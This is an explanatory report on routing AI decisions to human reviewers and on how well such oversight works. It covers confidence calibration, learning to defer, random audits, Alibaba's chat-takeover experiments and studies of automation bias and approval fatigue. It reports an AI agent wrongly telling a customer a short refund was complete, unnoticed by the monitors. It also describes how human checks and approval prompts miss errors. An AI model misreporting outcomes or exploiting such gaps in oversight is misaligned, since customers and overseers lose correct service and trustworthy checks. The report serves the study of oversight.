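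#### What a wrong score does to the rule

Suppose a refund agent is overconfident by nine points, the average gap in Michael and colleagues' study. When it reports 95% confidence, *p* appears to be 0.05 and the rule leaves the case to the AI. But *p* is actually 0.14, so a review would have been worth $1.60 after its cost. For a block, the same mistake would waste $268. Underconfidence fills the queue with cases the AI would have got right.

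If every score is nine points too high, the order of the cases stays the same, so a team that reviews the 1,000 least certain refunds will pick the same 1,000. The error does harm when the company compares scores with a cost threshold or ranks refunds against blocks, because both require actual probabilities. In Saketos and colleagues' medical test, a rule that used the agreement score without correcting it had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of their best learning method.

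To recalibrate a score, a company can take past cases whose correct outcome it knows, group them by score, and use each group's observed error rate as *p*. It should do this separately for different kinds of case, because a score of 90% may correspond to different error rates for late parcels and allegations of fraud.

### Learning to defer

An older approach chooses cases using only the AI's confidence, without considering the person who takes over. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow studied the trade-off between a classifier's errors and the number of cases it declines to decide. If the penalty for declining a case is always the same, the classifier should decide only when it is confident enough.

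In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue that the software should also take account of the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses, an alternative they call "learning to defer". In their example, if the software is unsure about an unusual, unpigmented form of skin cancer but the doctor is even worse at spotting it, the software should make the diagnosis. They show that learning to defer reduces to Chow's approach when the reviewer's expected loss is the same in every case.

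On a courier platform, for example, the software might have a 25% chance of error on badly lit selfies and the human reviewer 30%, so passing those cases to her would increase errors. On suspicious logins, the software might be wrong only 12% of the time, but the reviewer only 2%, because she can ask the courier about a new phone. A rule based on the software's confidence would send her the selfies first, whereas comparing the two error rates would send her the logins.

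To teach software such a rule, developers collect past cases with the correct outcome and the reviewer's decision for each. They then train the software to decide each case and to determine whether to keep it or pass it to a reviewer. During training, they score the final decision, whether the software or the reviewer made it, so the software's score rises only when the whole process gets better results.

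Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the method a firmer mathematical basis. If every error counts equally and reviews are free, the best policy sends a case to the expert whenever the software is no more likely than the expert to be right. This is the cost rule with *L* = 1 and *r* = 0, and a developer can add a cost for each review. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as another possible answer, alongside answers such as "refund" and "refuse". Their training method leads to the best policy if the software is flexible enough and has enough data.

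They also show why training the software first and adding a routing rule later can be a mistake. In their example, most cases come from a group the expert judges perfectly, and the rest come from a group where simple software could do well. Software trained on all the cases will divide its limited capacity between the two groups and may do badly on both. If it learns alongside the routing rule, it can leave the expert's group to the expert and specialise in the other. This matters less for a large language model than for the simple classifier in the example, but a company that fine-tunes a small model to save money could have the same problem.

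Learned routing can also reproduce or reduce reviewers' bias. If reviewers are harsher than the software on couriers with foreign names, a rule that accounts for this would send them fewer of those cases. But the company needs reliable data on outcomes to detect the bias. If it trains the rule to match reviewers' decisions, biased decisions will count as correct.

The main obstacle in service work is getting the data. A company rarely knows the correct outcome of a disputed refund, and gig workers come and go, so *q* keeps changing. Madras and colleagues suggest learning from many decision-makers at once, but this would model an average reviewer rather than the one on duty. Their tests used partly simulated decision-makers because real data were hard to get. Most companies could probably get much of the benefit by using separate error rates for a dozen kinds of case.

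### Sending a reviewer part of a case

A company can also save reviewers' time by asking them about only some parts of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this dispatching. They tested it on researchers' peer reviews of papers submitted to a conference, not on service work.

Tan and colleagues divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity, and whether the evidence supports the claims. A language model rated all ten. The method then added human ratings for a few selected aspects to predict the average score, from 1 to 10, that reviewers gave the paper. The data were 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021.

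The rule for choosing which aspects a person should rate multiplies each aspect's importance to the final score by how much of the variation in human ratings the AI's ratings leave unexplained. A constant bias in the AI's ratings is therefore no reason to ask a person. If the AI always rates clarity one point too high, the prediction can subtract the point, and a person's rating adds nothing.

When people rated three of the ten aspects, the average prediction error was within 0.013 points of the error when they rated all ten. For one model, GPT-5-mini, the error was slightly lower with three aspects (0.475) than with all ten (0.481). Predictions from that model's ratings alone were off by about 0.70. Choosing the aspects where people and the AI seemed most likely to disagree worked clearly worse, which is evidence against the popular idea of sending people the cases where they would disagree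 with the AI.

The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. A fixed list of those three did just as well. A platform that blocks couriers might similarly find, for example, that a person should always compare the photos and hear the courier's explanation, while software can check delivery times. A short list would be much easier than a formula to explain to reviewers and courts.

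This test was retrospective, so no reviewer actually assessed only three aspects. A language model extracted the human ratings from finished reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviewers. Tan and colleagues therefore call their results probably optimistic. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still closed about 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's ratings alone and using all the ratings combined. They make no claim about hours saved, since a reviewer has to read the paper whichever questions she answers. Someone reviewing a courier's file would also have to read it regardless, though this is a smaller problem.

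The rule also never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it and the ratings hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always have a person judge such aspects. In service work, injuries and threats of violence would be obvious candidates, because they are serious but too rare to affect an average much.

### Why some confident decisions need a random check

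A company that reviews only the cases its AI is unsure about learns nothing about the confident ones. Suppose the first five refund decisions reviewed at a given confidence level are all correct. The company estimates the error rate at zero and stops reviewing at that level. If the true rate is 15%, it won't find out, because no one determines the correct answer in cases left to the AI.

In experiments by Saketos and colleagues, this happened to a rule that relied on plain averages. Their method starts by assuming the worst about each confidence level and sends cases to experts until the evidence is good enough. Lykouris and Weng reserve a little review capacity for posts chosen mainly to help the software learn, with at most one such post waiting at a time.

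These methods learn efficiently while conditions stay the same. But a company may replace its language model or change its returns policy, and fraudsters adapt. Once a rule stops sending a type of case to reviewers, it receives no new data that would reveal a change in those cases. Reviewing a steady random sample can reveal the change, though it takes longer. Tan and colleagues also recommend random sampling, because an AI repeats its mistakes across many cases.

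The size of the sample depends on the error rate the company expects, *e*, and the margin it can accept, *d*. For a 95% level of confidence, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² × *e*(1 − *e*) / *d*².

With an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 750 cases. A margin of half a point requires four times as many, about 3,000. The total number of decisions makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 750 cases is enough for 50,000 chats or a million.

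At three minutes each, 750 checks take about 16% of one working day for the team of 40 reviewers, which is a small load when spread over a month. But the company needs a separate sample for each rate it wants to measure. If one chat in 20 ends in a refused refund, a random 750 will contain only about 38 refusals, too few to estimate reliably how often the AI wrongly refuses customers. The company should draw a separate sample of 750 refusals.

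Estimating how often very rare errors occur takes far larger samples. Among the 9,722 unflagged courier accounts, a random sample of 750 would contain one or two of the 20 bad ones on average, and would have about a one in five chance of containing none. From such a sample, a platform could reasonably conclude that its software misses few bad accounts, but it couldn't tell whether the number was 5 or 50.

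The calculation also assumes that auditors make no mistakes. An auditor who is wrong 5% of the time will catch 95% of the AI's errors but also mark 5% of its correct decisions as wrong. A true error rate of 2% will then look like 6.8%, and a larger sample won't correct this. The company can correct most of it by having a second person check the roughly 51 cases in 750 that the first auditor marked as wrong. If the two auditors' mistakes are unrelated and the company counts only the errors both of them find, the estimate falls to about 2.05%. The second auditor shouldn't know what the first one decided, so the company should mix in some cases that the first one passed.

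## Taking over from an AI during a customer conversation

A routing rule often has only the customer's first message to go on. Some chats that look simple at first turn out to be too hard for the AI, and a person has to take over partway through. The best evidence on how well this works is an experiment on Taobao that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, nearly two years after Alibaba ran it.

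### How the experiment worked

From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of Alibaba's remote gig workers supervised an AI agent on standard ("AI-eligible") chats and handled all their other chats themselves, while another 345 handled every chat themselves. Alibaba assigned workers to the two groups at random. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed from the first two weeks of August, when nobody had the agent. Their data cover 680,676 chats, of which 39,432 (5.8%) were AI-eligible.

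About 55% of the chats that the AI agent took on concerned payments. Only 12% concerned after-sales problems such as returns, although these made up nearly half of all chats in the experiment. The agent finished about 46% of its payment chats without a human taking over, but only about 8% of its after-sales chats.

The agent identified the problem from the order record and earlier messages, asked follow-up questions, and proposed a solution from the same decision trees that Alibaba's workers had to follow. Two programs monitored each chat. One set off what can be called an emotional alarm when the customer's wording suggested frustration or doubt. The other set off a technical alarm when the request changed into something the agent couldn't handle. The worker took over after either alarm or on her own judgement.

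Neither program was designed to check whether the agent's answers were right. In an example chat from the paper, a customer who had paid 653 complained of receiving only 598 back. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest. If the customer had politely accepted the agent's answer, neither program would probably have raised an alarm.

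### Shorter chats, lower ratings

| Effect of the AI agent | AI-eligible chats | Chats people handled alone | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (converted from logs) | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | +2.3 points, not significant | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.3 points, not significant |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055, not significant |

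Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients directly as percentages, which is a close approximation for small effects but not for large ones. For one group of chats, they report a coefficient of −0.646, which means that duration is multiplied by e^−0.646, or about 0.52. Those chats were therefore about 48% shorter, not 65%.

The result for repeat contacts was not statistically significant, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 5.2. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI agent may well have left slightly more problems unsolved than people did.

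Ratings rose on the chats that workers handled from start to finish. The researchers attribute this to the agent taking over some of the routine typing, which left workers more attention for everything else. Workers had as many chats open at once as before, but they switched away from their own chats slightly less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one, a small drop from an average of more than 200 seconds.

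Pay may also have contributed. AI-eligible chats apparently carried no quality bonus, so a worker with three chats open now had a financial reason to favour her own customers. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of a lighter workload because both changes happened at the same time.

### Four ways a chat could go

To find out when takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by what happened in them. They matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone. They based the matches on twelve characteristics, such as the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past ratings.

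| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating | Rated chats, including matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alarm | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.007, not significant | 1,667 |
| Emotional alarm | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 | 446 |
| Worker took over on her own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points, weak evidence | −0.524 | 418 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points, not significant | −0.858 | 1,208 |

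People took over almost two-thirds of the chats, even though Alibaba had picked the easiest ones for the agent. The 2024 system therefore usually started conversations that a person finished. A newer model would presumably finish more, but the chats it still handed over might be harder to rescue.

Takeovers after a technical alarm went well. The chats took about a fifth longer than if a person had handled them from the start, and customers were about as satisfied.

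Chats with emotional alarms explain only a small part of the fall in ratings, although they have attracted the most attention. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that a rescue may not work at all once the customer has strong negative feelings. Weighting each group's change by its share of chats gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 from the randomised comparison. Emotional alarms account for about 0.08 points of this total, and chats without any takeover for about 0.30.

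Most of the damage to ratings came from chats that triggered no alert and in which no worker stepped in. Since these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated, not what it did for them. That is plausible, though some may have given up on getting help. Improving how workers take over chats would not have helped these customers, because no worker was involved.

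#### What matching can't fix

The workers were assigned at random, but the four groups were not, because an emotional alarm depends on what happens during the chat. Matching on the first message can't account for that. Suppose one customer in ten gets angry no matter who answers, and these customers give an average rating of 1.5 while everyone else averages 3.8. The overall average would be 3.57, the same as in the experiment. If the alarm picks out exactly the angry customers and the researchers compare them with typical customers who started out equally calm, they will find a drop of about two points, even if the agent served everyone as well as a person would have.

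The table probably overstates the harm in this group, though some of it is real, since some customers surely became angry because of the agent. For chats without a takeover, the bias should run the other way, because the alarms had already removed the angriest customers and the hardest questions. The fall of 0.858 points may therefore be too small, and the time saved too large. It would be better to run the same anger-detection program on the chats that people handled alone, and then compare the angry customers in the two groups.

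There were also few ratings. Ratings fell 0.40 points more after an emotional alarm than after a voluntary takeover, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.50 points. The evidence from repeat contacts is stronger, with a gap of 9.2 percentage points and a margin of error of about 5.6. Repeat contacts are arguably also the better measure of a rescue, since a customer who rates the whole chat may rate the worker down for what the AI agent said before she took over.

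### Do workers try less after a late takeover?

Wang and colleagues argue that emotional takeovers go badly partly because they come too late. Technical alarms and voluntary takeovers mostly came early in a chat, when customers were still fairly calm, while emotional alarms came later. By then, they argue, workers saw little chance of saving the conversation and put in less effort. They link this to "learned helplessness", which means giving up after learning that one's actions make no difference.

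| After the takeover | Technical alarm | Emotional alarm | Worker's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's average reply time | 20.0 seconds | 21.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Chats in which the worker was proactive | 58% | 44% | 57% |

The last row comes from a language model that scored the workers' messages, for example on whether they explained things and followed up without being asked. Two research assistants checked 500 chats and agreed with almost all of its scores. After emotional alarms, workers also asked fewer useful questions and offered less specific solutions than in other takeovers, but they showed as much empathy.

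Only some of this is evidence of lower effort. A worker who arrives late will have a smaller share of the exchanges however hard she tries, so the drop to 43% may not reflect effort. The difference in reply time between the two kinds of alarm is within the margin of error. Workers may have asked fewer questions because the agent had already asked them. The lower proactivity and the roughly 10% fewer messages are harder to explain in other ways and suggest that workers held back.

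Learned helplessness is still a doubtful explanation. The 302 workers handled 972 emotional alarms in 17 days, or about three each, which gave them very little chance to learn that rescuing a conversation is hopeless. They may have learned it from angry customers in earlier jobs. A simpler explanation is that dealing with an angry customer is unpleasant and, without a quality bonus, workers gained nothing from doing it well.

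The missing bonus can't be the whole explanation, because workers got no bonus after technical alarms either, and those takeovers went well. It could still have mattered more when customers were angry. A worker may be willing to answer a simple question properly for a flat rate, but not to spend ten minutes winning back someone who is insulting her.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of a late takeover from the effect of the customer's anger, because the program could detect frustration only after the customer expressed it. Voluntary takeovers came earlier and were followed by fewer repeat contacts, but workers may have chosen chats they knew they could save. Alibaba didn't record whether those chats had technical or emotional problems. To test the effect of timing, a company could lower the emotional alarm's threshold for a random half of its supervisors. If late takeovers cause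 repeat contacts, the earlier alarms should reduce them by more than enough to justify the extra interruptions. The company could vary the bonus in the same experiment.

### When the worker sends every message

A company can avoid takeovers by having the AI write drafts for a worker who talks to the customer throughout. Alibaba tested this on Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024, about six months before the takeover experiment. *Generative AI in Action* reports that Alibaba gave an assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. The worker could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

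Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.042 points and shortened chats by about 1%. Workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and the estimated effect of using them was about four times as large. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not change, an estimate precise to within about half a percentage point.

In the two experiments, ratings rose when an AI advised a worker and fell when it talked to customers itself. The AI's role may not explain the difference, because the experiments also differed in the AI system, the types of chat and the experience of the workers. Their results on repeat contacts are easier to reconcile. Alibaba's rules limited what anyone could offer a customer, and neither the assistant nor the agent could go beyond them. If a returns policy didn't cover a customer's problem, for example, refusing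 faster or more politely would leave it unsolved.

Even drafts did not help everyone. Ratings rose by 0.812 points among the fifth of workers with the lowest previous ratings but fell by 0.283 points among the fifth with the highest. Blind trust is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the top workers used the assistant least and were the most sceptical of it. *Generative AI in Action* suggests that the assistant disrupted their routine. When they used it, they spent more time away in other chats, often new ones, and replied more slowly later in the original conversation. The evidence for the extra time away is fairly weak.

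The size of these gaps is also somewhat uncertain. When a company ranks workers by a month of ratings, some at the top will have been lucky and some at the bottom unlucky, and their later ratings will tend to move back towards the average. Comparing top workers who had the assistant with top workers who didn't should remove this effect, and the researchers say the random assignment allows that comparison.

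*Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (Zhang and Narayandas, 2025) reports another field experiment on AI suggestions for customer service employees. Wang and colleagues summarise that the suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' mood in some chats but performed poorly when an employee had to recover from an earlier service failure. Harvard D3's article on the experiment adds that companies shouldn't treat AI systems used one after another as independent. On Taobao, customers had usually failed to get help from a simple chatbot before they reached the AI agent, so some were probably already impatient.

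### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

Every supervisor in the takeover experiment also handled her own chats. A company could instead have some workers only supervise the AI. Wang and colleagues expect these specialists to notice a customer's frustration sooner and step in more willingly, but they didn't test this. They also expect specialists to lose touch with ordinary customer problems and to suffer from constant contact with angry people.

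The experiment's figures suggest how concentrated that work would be. The agent's chats led to about 440 takeovers a day, including 57 after emotional alarms. At the average workload of about 45 chats a day, ten specialists could have handled them all, with perhaps a few more to watch the remaining chats. Each would have dealt with about six emotional alarms a day, compared with roughly one a week for a worker in the mixed roles.

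Ten people would be easy to train, and they would soon have far more practice than the 302 workers had. But six hostile customers a day is a lot to ask of someone on piece rates. According to the Tuck School of Business, Lu thinks specialists would need extra training, incentives and recognition. For gig workers, the most useful incentive would probably be a higher rate each time they take over a conversation with an emotional customer.

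Workers in mixed roles, who supervise the AI and also handle their own chats, keep their knowledge of ordinary problems, and in the experiment the customers they served themselves gave higher ratings. But the workers may dislike the mix. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas studied a meal delivery company that gave its staff AI help. Those who worked only in chat reported feeling better, especially if they were new or had performed poorly. Those who also worked in other channels felt worse, apparently because the AI changed what they compared their other work with. These employees combined different channels, not supervision with their own chats, so the finding may not apply to mixed roles.

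A company can use different arrangements for different takeovers. Technical alarms could go to the worker who already has the chat, since those takeovers worked well, and emotional alarms could go to a small trained team whose members rotate back to ordinary chats. For emotional alarms, the customer would have to deal with one more person, but that matters less if the first worker hadn't been following the conversation.

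### Remote drivers

Ride-hailing companies face a similar staffing question when people drive cars remotely. *Human in the Loop Automation* (Benjaafar, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study a service with fewer remote drivers than cars. In the main model, a remote driver controls one car from when it sets off to collect a passenger until the trip ends, and is then free to drive any other car. Despite the paper's title, nobody in this model takes over from an AI.

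They find that hiring fewer drivers can sometimes increase the number of passengers served. *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services* (Yang, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the model, approximates pick-up time as the average trip time divided by the square root of one more than the number of idle cars. Suppose there are 100 cars, the average trip takes ten minutes and demand is very high. With 100 drivers, no car is idle for long, and the nearest free one is on average ten minutes away. Each ride then occupies a car for 20 minutes, so the service completes five rides a minute. With 91 drivers, nine cars are always idle, pick-up takes about 3.2 minutes and the service completes about 6.9 rides a minute.

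In simulations with New York taxi data, choosing the best number of drivers for 4,000 cars raised the share of requests served by 20.7%. With 8,000 cars, the service could use 42% fewer drivers than cars and still serve about as many people.

This result depends on distance, so it gives a chat company no reason to expect better service from fewer supervisors. A shared pool is more relevant. On Taobao, an alarm went to the worker assigned to the chat, even if she was busy with three other customers and a colleague was idle. Sending alarms to whoever is free would shorten the wait, but that person would have to read the conversation first.

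Yang also discusses a future in which remote drivers help only when an automated car meets a situation it can't handle, and cites an estimate of about one driver for every 15,000 cars. The agent on Taobao needed a person in almost two chats out of three, so nothing like that ratio was possible there. Waiting is also likely to make a frustrated customer angrier, whereas a car can often stop somewhere safe until a driver is free.

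## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

In the courier example, the reviewer is right nine times in ten. That figure keeps the arithmetic simple, but real reviewers may be far more or less accurate. Many companies depend on how accurate they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which rely mainly on people to evaluate the results.

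The argument that a human check makes decisions more reliable has four premises:

1. The reviewer can tell a right decision from a wrong one using what is on her screen.
2. She forms her own judgement instead of adopting the AI's.
3. She has enough time, and a reason to use it.
4. She corrects more errors than she introduces.

If the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, decisions become more reliable by definition. The other premises matter mainly as reasons to expect that she will. Researchers have tested those premises on fact-checking, figures in company documents, and programmers who supervise AI agents. The results probably apply fairly well to a reviewer of decisions about couriers if she only looks at a screen and doesn't contact the courier.

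### What the reviewer can tell from the screen

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and decided whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task.

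Workers caught 82% of the errors where a number in the suggestion was garbled, and about 77% of those where the suggestion came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that they had to apply the reporting rules to see, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table the suggestion was correct, but workers had to know two accounting methods to recognise this, and only 21% got it right.

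A refund reviewer will therefore probably notice if the agent proposes €420 for a €240 blender. She is much less likely to notice if it misreads an exception in the returns policy. She may also catch a smaller share of the errors than participants did in the experiment, where four of the seven suggestions that counted were wrong. People who keep finding errors have good reason to keep looking, and no company would use an AI that was wrong that often.

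Errors are harder to find when everything else looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and an AI agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a "silent defect", an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. Although the instructions warned that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. They readily spotted faults that made the checks fail.

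Participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place. A company therefore can't find the missed errors by asking reviewers how sure they are. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Sometimes the screen leaves out what the reviewer most needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents that work on people's files. In 31 of them, the agent asked for approval of a command without showing how it would affect the files. Someone reviewing a decision about a courier would be in the same position if the screen showed "apply status 3" instead of "this courier can't work from tonight".

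### Trusting the AI too much, or too little

Automation bias undermines the assumption that reviewers form their own judgement. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces. People commit errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as a flag on an honest courier. They commit errors of omission when they miss a problem, such as a rented-out account with a low fraud score, because the system didn't flag it.

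*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All of the four had experts doing their own kind of work. Most of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, so some of the measured bias may be lack of interest. That is only partly reassuring, because a gig worker on piece rates may have more in common with those online workers than with the experts.

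Reviewers' attitudes towards AI also matter. Among participants in the experiment by Beck and colleagues who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who liked AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

People can also trust an AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. The screen showed a calibrated estimate, from the language model GPT-4o, of the probability that the statement was true.

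When GPT-4o was confident, participants would have done better by copying it. Their main problem was overrating their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing participants' distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1 points. In an earlier study, by contrast, radiologists judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight.

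The same participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a 50% chance. They used the AI's confidence to decide how closely to check, then overruled the AI too readily. Reviewers can therefore trust the software both too much and too little on the same case.

A reviewer can also count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's advice as independent of what they know, although both rest partly on the same facts. For example, if a courier's fraud score is high because his selfie matches poorly, a reviewer who sees both the score and the selfie may think she has two reasons to block him when she has only one.

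### Rare errors and long sessions

As software makes fewer errors, reviewing its decisions becomes duller. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that people detect a signal less well the rarer it is and the longer they watch for it. If a refund agent is wrong once in 500 decisions and a reviewer checks 100 a day, she will see about one error a week.

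The best recent figures on how people respond when asked to approve an AI's work come from programmers who use AI agents. Claude Code, the programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. They rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented.

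The 97% may mean that many users click without reading, as Anthropic infers, or that most of the commands were harmless. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence of careless approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

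Anthropic published this study to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check. The testers' own files were not at risk, so real users may be more careful, although a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's measurements suggest that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

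A visible failure can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they did one faultless task in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Quotas and pay per case

None of these experiments varied a daily quota, so the evidence on quotas is indirect. Participants who fixed a silent defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. In the experiment with emissions tables, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong. Extra time seems to help only if the reviewer knows what to look for, but she can't do a real check if her quota leaves no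 time to open the evidence.

Piece rates reward the quicker decision. Suppose a reviewer earns $1 per file. She can confirm a block in two minutes, but clearing a courier takes six because she has to contact him and write down her reasons. She therefore earns $30 an hour by confirming blocks and $10 an hour by clearing couriers. A quota of 120 files in six working hours has a similar effect without changing her pay, because it allows three minutes per file and each clearance takes six.

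Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this by requiring half their workers to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These workers rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors than the others, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy didn't fall. The extra work apparently made people reluctant to disagree. For couriers, this would still be worse on balance if a wrongful block does more harm than a wrongful clearance.

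The researchers offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely. Workers may also have been trying hard already, and the difficult tables may have been beyond them.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit when the AI's output is approved. Pay on Taobao conflicted with this recommendation because supervisors earned nothing extra for stepping in. Reviewers could instead be paid by the hour, or at a piece rate that reflects how long each decision takes.

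### Errors corrected and errors introduced

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether people improve an AI's decisions. It reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, comparing people working with an AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss. The loss was 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between set options.

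The combination did better than people working alone by 0.64. Which comparison matters depends on what the company could do instead. A shop that could leave refunds to the AI should care whether adding a reviewer makes the AI's decisions worse. An EU platform that must have a person decide on blocks can't use the software alone, so the gain over an unaided reviewer is more relevant to it.

The result also depended on who was better at the task: combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 where people were better and reduced it by 0.54 where the AI was. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs in the same experiment, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing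 when to overrule the AI.

Newer fact-checking experiments fit this pattern. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people with AI help were right 66% of the time, while the AI alone was right 70% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues compared several arrangements in a second experiment:

| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
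| People who saw the estimate | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

People helped when the AI was unsure. In the first experiment, when the AI put the odds at even, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the AI was confident, they mostly made the results worse.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated how accurate decisions would be with the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. Alone, the model judged 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. If people saw its estimates and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. This prediction assumes people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. If they did, a human check that barely reduced accuracy with the old model would reduce it by 3.4 percentage points with the new one.

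Simple arithmetic explains why. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly changes. She improves reliability only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*, or *c*/*w* > (1 − *e*)/*e*.

If the AI errs in 4% of cases, human review reduces the total number of errors only when the share of errors corrected (*c*) is more than 24 times the share of correct decisions wrongly changed (*w*). A reviewer who corrects 75% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct decisions has a ratio of 37.5, well above that threshold. If the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the ratio must exceed 49, and the same reviewer introduces more errors than she corrects.

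### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate doesn't measure the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects (*c*) or the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes (*w*). Suppose two reviewers each check 10,000 decisions from an AI that errs in 4% of cases. One reviews carefully, correcting 75% of the errors and wrongly changing 2% of the correct decisions. The other changes 4.92% of decisions at random. Both override 492 decisions, but the first corrects 300 of the 400 errors, while the second changes only about 20 of them.

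| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 400 | 300 | about 20 |
| Correct decisions spoiled, out of 9,600 | 192 | about 472 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Reliability after review | 97.1% | 91.5% |

Without any review, reliability would be 96%. One reviewer raises it by about one percentage point, while the other catches only one error in 20 and lowers it by more than four. A manager who sees only their override rates would think they were equally good.

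### Planted cases and blind review

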